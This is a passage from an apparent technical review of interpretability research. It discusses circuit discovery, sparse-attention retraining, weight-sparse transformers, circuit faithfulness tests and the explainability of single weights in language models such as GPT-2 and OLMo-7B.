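Méloux and colleagues also consider the practical reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it makes good predictions. Wang and colleagues' circuit made one prediction that held up. If the model avoids names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. When they added a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

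### Why a circuit isn't a winning ticket

A winning ticket has to learn as well as the full network when trained alone. Wang, Conmy, Bhaskar and their colleagues used GPT-2's trained weights without retraining them, so they showed only that their circuits can do narrow tasks when the rest of the network is removed. A circuit that picks the right name may be useless for writing the rest of the sentence.

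These circuits don't run on their own. In ACDC and edge pruning, a removed connection still carries a value, which the full model has to compute from the altered sentence, so leaving out 98.8% of the connections saves no computation. It doesn't remove 98.8% of the weights either, because a head uses the same query weights for everything it reads from the residual stream, and those weights remain when one of its incoming connections is deleted.

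A search over masks can also create an ability that the model didn't have, as the strong lottery tickets in random networks show. To check for this, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a small trained transformer's weights and searched it for a circuit that copied the original model's behaviour. All the methods did better on the trained network. But when zeros replaced the removed parts, Michel and colleagues' gradient score and a method that learns a mask over heads and other parts also had some success on the scrambled network. Bhaskar and colleagues, whose edge pruning also learns a mask, don't report this control.

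We can't tell whether Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are a ticket without running the retraining test on them. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each of GPT-2 small's weight matrices with the product of two sparse ones, then trained the non-zero values under a fixed mask to repair the accumulated errors. This retraining covered the whole model, started from weights fitted to the trained ones, and came before the search for circuits, so it doesn't show whether a circuit could learn its task alone. They chose sparse matrices partly because earlier work had found much smaller circuits in models trained with few connections from the start.

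## Models retrained to use few connections

Wang and colleagues searched for a circuit in GPT-2 without retraining it. Other researchers have first trained a model to use few connections and then looked for circuits. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduced the connections between tokens inside each head, starting from models that others had already trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reduced the connections between neurons by setting most weights to zero, in small models that they trained from scratch at OpenAI. The circuits became much smaller in both studies, but these results don't establish whether the original models had been using such small circuits all along.

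### A gate on every connection

Because of the softmax, an ordinary head can't stop reading from a token completely. A penalty on small shares would make them smaller still, but some information would get through. Draye and colleagues therefore put a gate on every connection in every head. If token $i$ is the reader, its gate on token $j$ is open with probability

$$P(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j),$$

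where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's usual query and key and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The head then computes its softmax shares $a_{ij}$ as before, but adds up only the values behind open gates:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The gates add no weights, so a trained model's weights fit the new design unchanged. The random gates disrupt the model at first, but it recovers within a small number of training steps.

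In the toy sentence "Ann hurt herself", the scores for "herself" as reader were 2, −2 and 0. The gates on the three tokens are therefore open with probabilities 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50, and the expected number of open gates is 1.5. The amount the head writes depends on which ones open:

| Open gates | Amount written |
|---|---|
| All three | 3.09 |
| "Ann" only | 2.60 |
| "hurt" and "herself" | 0.49 |
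| None | 0 |

Removing the connection from "Ann" before the softmax raised the output to 3.64. These gates act after the softmax, so closing the one for "Ann" leaves the other shares unchanged, and the output falls to 0.49. Closing every gate makes the head's output zero without an attention sink. After retraining, GPT-2's attention to the first token was mostly confined to the first three layers, while in the original model it stayed high in the later layers.

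A closed gate blocks a token's value, but the token's score still counts in the softmax total, so the token can still change how much the head takes from other tokens.

### Closing gates until the loss reaches a limit

Draye and colleagues minimised the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ stayed at or below a target $\tau$. In practice, they trained the weights to minimise

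$$\sum_{\text{gates}}P(\text{open})+\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}-\tau)$$

and let $\lambda$ adjust itself. It falls while the loss is below the target, which leaves more pressure to close gates, and rises when the loss goes above it. When OLMo-7B's loss jumped about a quarter of the way through training, the pressure eased automatically until the model had recovered. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's cap on perplexity worked in a similar way, but they froze the weights and gave each head a single gate for all texts. Here the weights can change too.

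The table shows the results for GPT-2 small and for OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights.

| Model | Original loss | Target | Final loss | Connections open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

These increases in loss raise perplexity by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. Sparsity itself may raise perplexity somewhat more, because the sparse models had extra training (1.2 million steps for GPT-2) and the originals had none.

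On standard benchmarks, the sparse OLMo scored close to the original. Draye and colleagues also ran a smaller but better-controlled experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, training a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens. With about 0.4% of its connections open, the sparse version found a sentence hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense version. On a similar test with a hidden passkey, the sparse version scored 92.2% and the dense version 92.5%. Both tests mainly require a model to copy something from earlier in the text, so the results are weak evidence about harder uses of a long context.

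### How many connections is 0.22%?

Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens. Connecting every token to every token would give 4,096 connections, but each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which leaves 2,080. The paper doesn't state which total its percentages refer to, so the table gives both. The Llama row is based on the assumption that its figure is for texts of the maximum length.

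| Model | Tokens | Open per head, allowed pairs only | Open per head, full grid | Open per reading token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 0.07–0.14 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 578 | 1,153 | 1.1–2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 134,000 | 268,000 | 16–33 |

The percentages for OLMo and Llama are almost the same, but a token in Llama reads from about 14 times as many others as a token in OLMo. In GPT-2, a typical head reads from nothing for at least 86% of tokens, but each token still has 10 to 20 open connections across the model's 144 heads.

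The starting point of 100% is also high because it counts every positive share, however small. In the toy head, the connection from "hurt", with a share of 0.016, counts as much as the one from "Ann", with 0.867. Many of the connections that training closed may have carried almost nothing.

### Different gates for different inputs

Each gate depends on a query and a key, so different sentences open different gates, and the open gates don't form a fixed subnetwork. Draye and colleagues trained a small transformer with this penalty to add two-digit numbers. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits it has to add. In the second layer, it attends to the carried digit only if there is one. A fixed mask would have to keep that connection for every sum or remove it for every sum.

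The sparse OLMo also has as many weights as the original. Draye and colleagues didn't remove any or reset them to earlier values, so their result isn't a winning ticket.

### Smaller circuits for single tasks

Draye and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind several narrow tasks, including the names task, copying a sequence, and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. They ranked the heads by how much the model's preference for the right answer fell when they replaced each head's output with its output on an altered sentence. They then counted how many of the top-ranked heads they had to keep, with the rest frozen, to recover 90% of that preference. They did the same for single connections between tokens.

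Depending on the task and model, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Part of the drop in connections is expected, because training left only one in several hundred open for a circuit to include. The drop in heads is more informative, although some of it probably comes from heads that training closed almost completely.

These counts come from rankings made separately for each sentence. A single ranking for the whole task gave broadly similar results. If the circuit changed with every sentence, it would explain much less.

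Sparse attention also made it easier to see why a head attends where it does. Draye and colleagues studied GPT-2 with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained substitute for the feed-forward layers that expresses their output as a sum of a few recognisable features. In ordinary models, dozens of heads can carry one feature's influence on another. When the sparse GPT-2 was prompted for the opposite of "large", only a few heads carried information from that word to the end of the prompt, and they attended to almost nothing else. The features that made them attend to "large" were related to size and opposites. This is one example, and the transcoder only approximates the model.

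### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Each model started dense, and they lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. They also limited the units active at once to about one in four.

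The researchers still computed gradients for the weights set to zero, so a removed weight could return if it grew large enough. Because the mask kept changing, these models, like Chen and colleagues' sparse vision transformers, aren't lottery tickets.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask that selects which nodes to keep, and they froze every removed node at its average value on the training text. A node is one hidden unit, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

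The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. This comparison also favours the sparse model because it counts every non-zero weight between two nodes in the circuit as a connection. If ten nodes take input from ten others, a dense model has 100 connections, while a sparse one may have only a handful.

One of these circuits closes a string in Python, where text that opens with a single quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for double marks. It works as follows:

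1. The first feed-forward layer turns the opening mark into two signals. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

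The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Researchers could not draw an attention circuit in this much detail in most models, because each part would connect to thousands of others.

### Sufficient and necessary

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were both sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when everything else is frozen at its average, and necessary if the full model fails when only the circuit is frozen. Their circuits passed both tests. The necessity test is useful because a search for a sufficient circuit may find a route to the answer that the full model hardly uses, and removing such a route would do little harm.

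They also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. In code with nested lists, the model has to close one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head triggers the double bracket if the average is high enough. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

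However, the same kind of search produced misleading circuits in Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Drori trained small weight-sparse models on children's stories and first repeated the main comparison with a dense model, counting nodes instead of connections, which removes the sparse models' built-in advantage. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

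Drori then made up a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the model had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. No model would have learned the nonsense task from stories, so that ability came from the mask, as it does in strong lottery tickets.

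The circuit for "he" and "she" also misrepresented how the full model uses attention. In the full model, the head that mattered attended strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head's attention was spread evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. From the circuit alone, a reader would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend to the name in particular.

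Finally, Drori tested whether circuits behave like the model on new sentences. In "when mia was at the park, leo hugged", the right continuation is "her", which refers to Mia, the first person named. During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the required loss. Many of these circuits used that wrong rule and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences.

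Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuits would have been larger. These failures are a problem with the search, not with sparse training. But they mean that a small, sufficient circuit is weak evidence about how a model works, even when the circuit is easy to read. Gao and colleagues accept part of this. Under a stricter standard, replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on ordinary text should do no harm, and this was much harder for their circuits to meet.

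### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips handle scattered zeros poorly. The researchers expect weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and so will probably never match the best models.

Removing more weights at a fixed model size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than the 124 million weights in GPT-2 small. They explained three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day of work. Large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted, according to OpenAI's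 *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

Draye and colleagues' method takes far less compute. They retrained OLMo-7B in 14 days on a single chip, changing its weights only through small add-on matrices.

### Can anyone explain a single weight?

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on general text. For each weight, they set it to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write about 100 short candidate rules for those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

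To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 1, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did *not* apply, which should recover little. A weight passed if its best rule recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

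The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. For the last column, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule on ten new text samples and required its average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
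| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense (general text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which were trained on the same text. The sparse one has about six times the share of explainable weights. Single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects that are hard to tell from noise, but sparse models also had a larger share of explainable weights among weights with effects of similar size. Still, about 85% to 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models failed the strictest test.

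Some of these may have a clear role that a short rule can't express. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit matters only inside an open string. Its best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use the previous eight. A rule also describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The researchers sampled weights from feed-forward layers, so the percentages don't cover attention.

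### A sparse solution may exist without being in use

Draye and colleagues suggest in their summary that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Their experiment supports this only in the sense that training can find another set of weights that doesn't need most of the connections. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the original model didn't need them.

In the earlier example, three heads each add 2 to the right word's score, and the wrong word scores 3. Suppose we retrain the model with a penalty on heads, and the first head now adds 6 while the other two add nothing. The model's answers and loss are the same as before. Removing the second and third heads from the retrained model changes nothing, but removing them from the original leaves the right word with a score of 2, which is less than 3, so the model gives the wrong answer. The original model therefore relied on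 at least two heads, even though a one-head solution was available.

Draye and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 with the sparse one and found that the two work differently. The models shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads for the names and years tasks. Of the open connections in each sparse head, 5% to 10% were among the strongest in the same head of the original, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random. They conclude that retraining reorganises the computation rather than merely removing unimportant connections. They did not aim to preserve the original circuits.

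The low overlap may exaggerate how much retraining changed the model. Many of the original model's strongest connections lead to the first token and carry little, and the sparse model has mostly dropped them. If Draye and colleagues had weighted each connection by the size of what it carries, the two models might have looked more alike.

A direct test would apply the sparse model's open gates to the original weights without retraining and measure the loss. The loss would probably rise sharply, since Li and colleagues' heavily pruned BERT did much better when its weights could adapt.

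The gap is wider for weight-sparse models, because they were never the dense models that researchers want to explain. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two kinds of model are similar, since they predict the same tokens poorly about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds. But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The bracket test is better evidence, because the researchers used the sparse circuit to predict a specific failure that dense models also had. However, any method that averages over the text would fail in the same way.

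Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate internal values between it and a particular dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model holds and uses similar information at that point, but not that it computes this information through the same few connections. The comparison is also limited because the sparse model had been trained to match the dense one.

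To learn what an existing model relies on, researchers have to study that model with its weights unchanged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, does this for feed-forward layers. It traces circuits through the ordinary hidden units of language models and finds them as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into simpler parts. Some of the sparsity that Gao and colleagues produced using a lot of compute may therefore already be present in dense models, at least outside attention.
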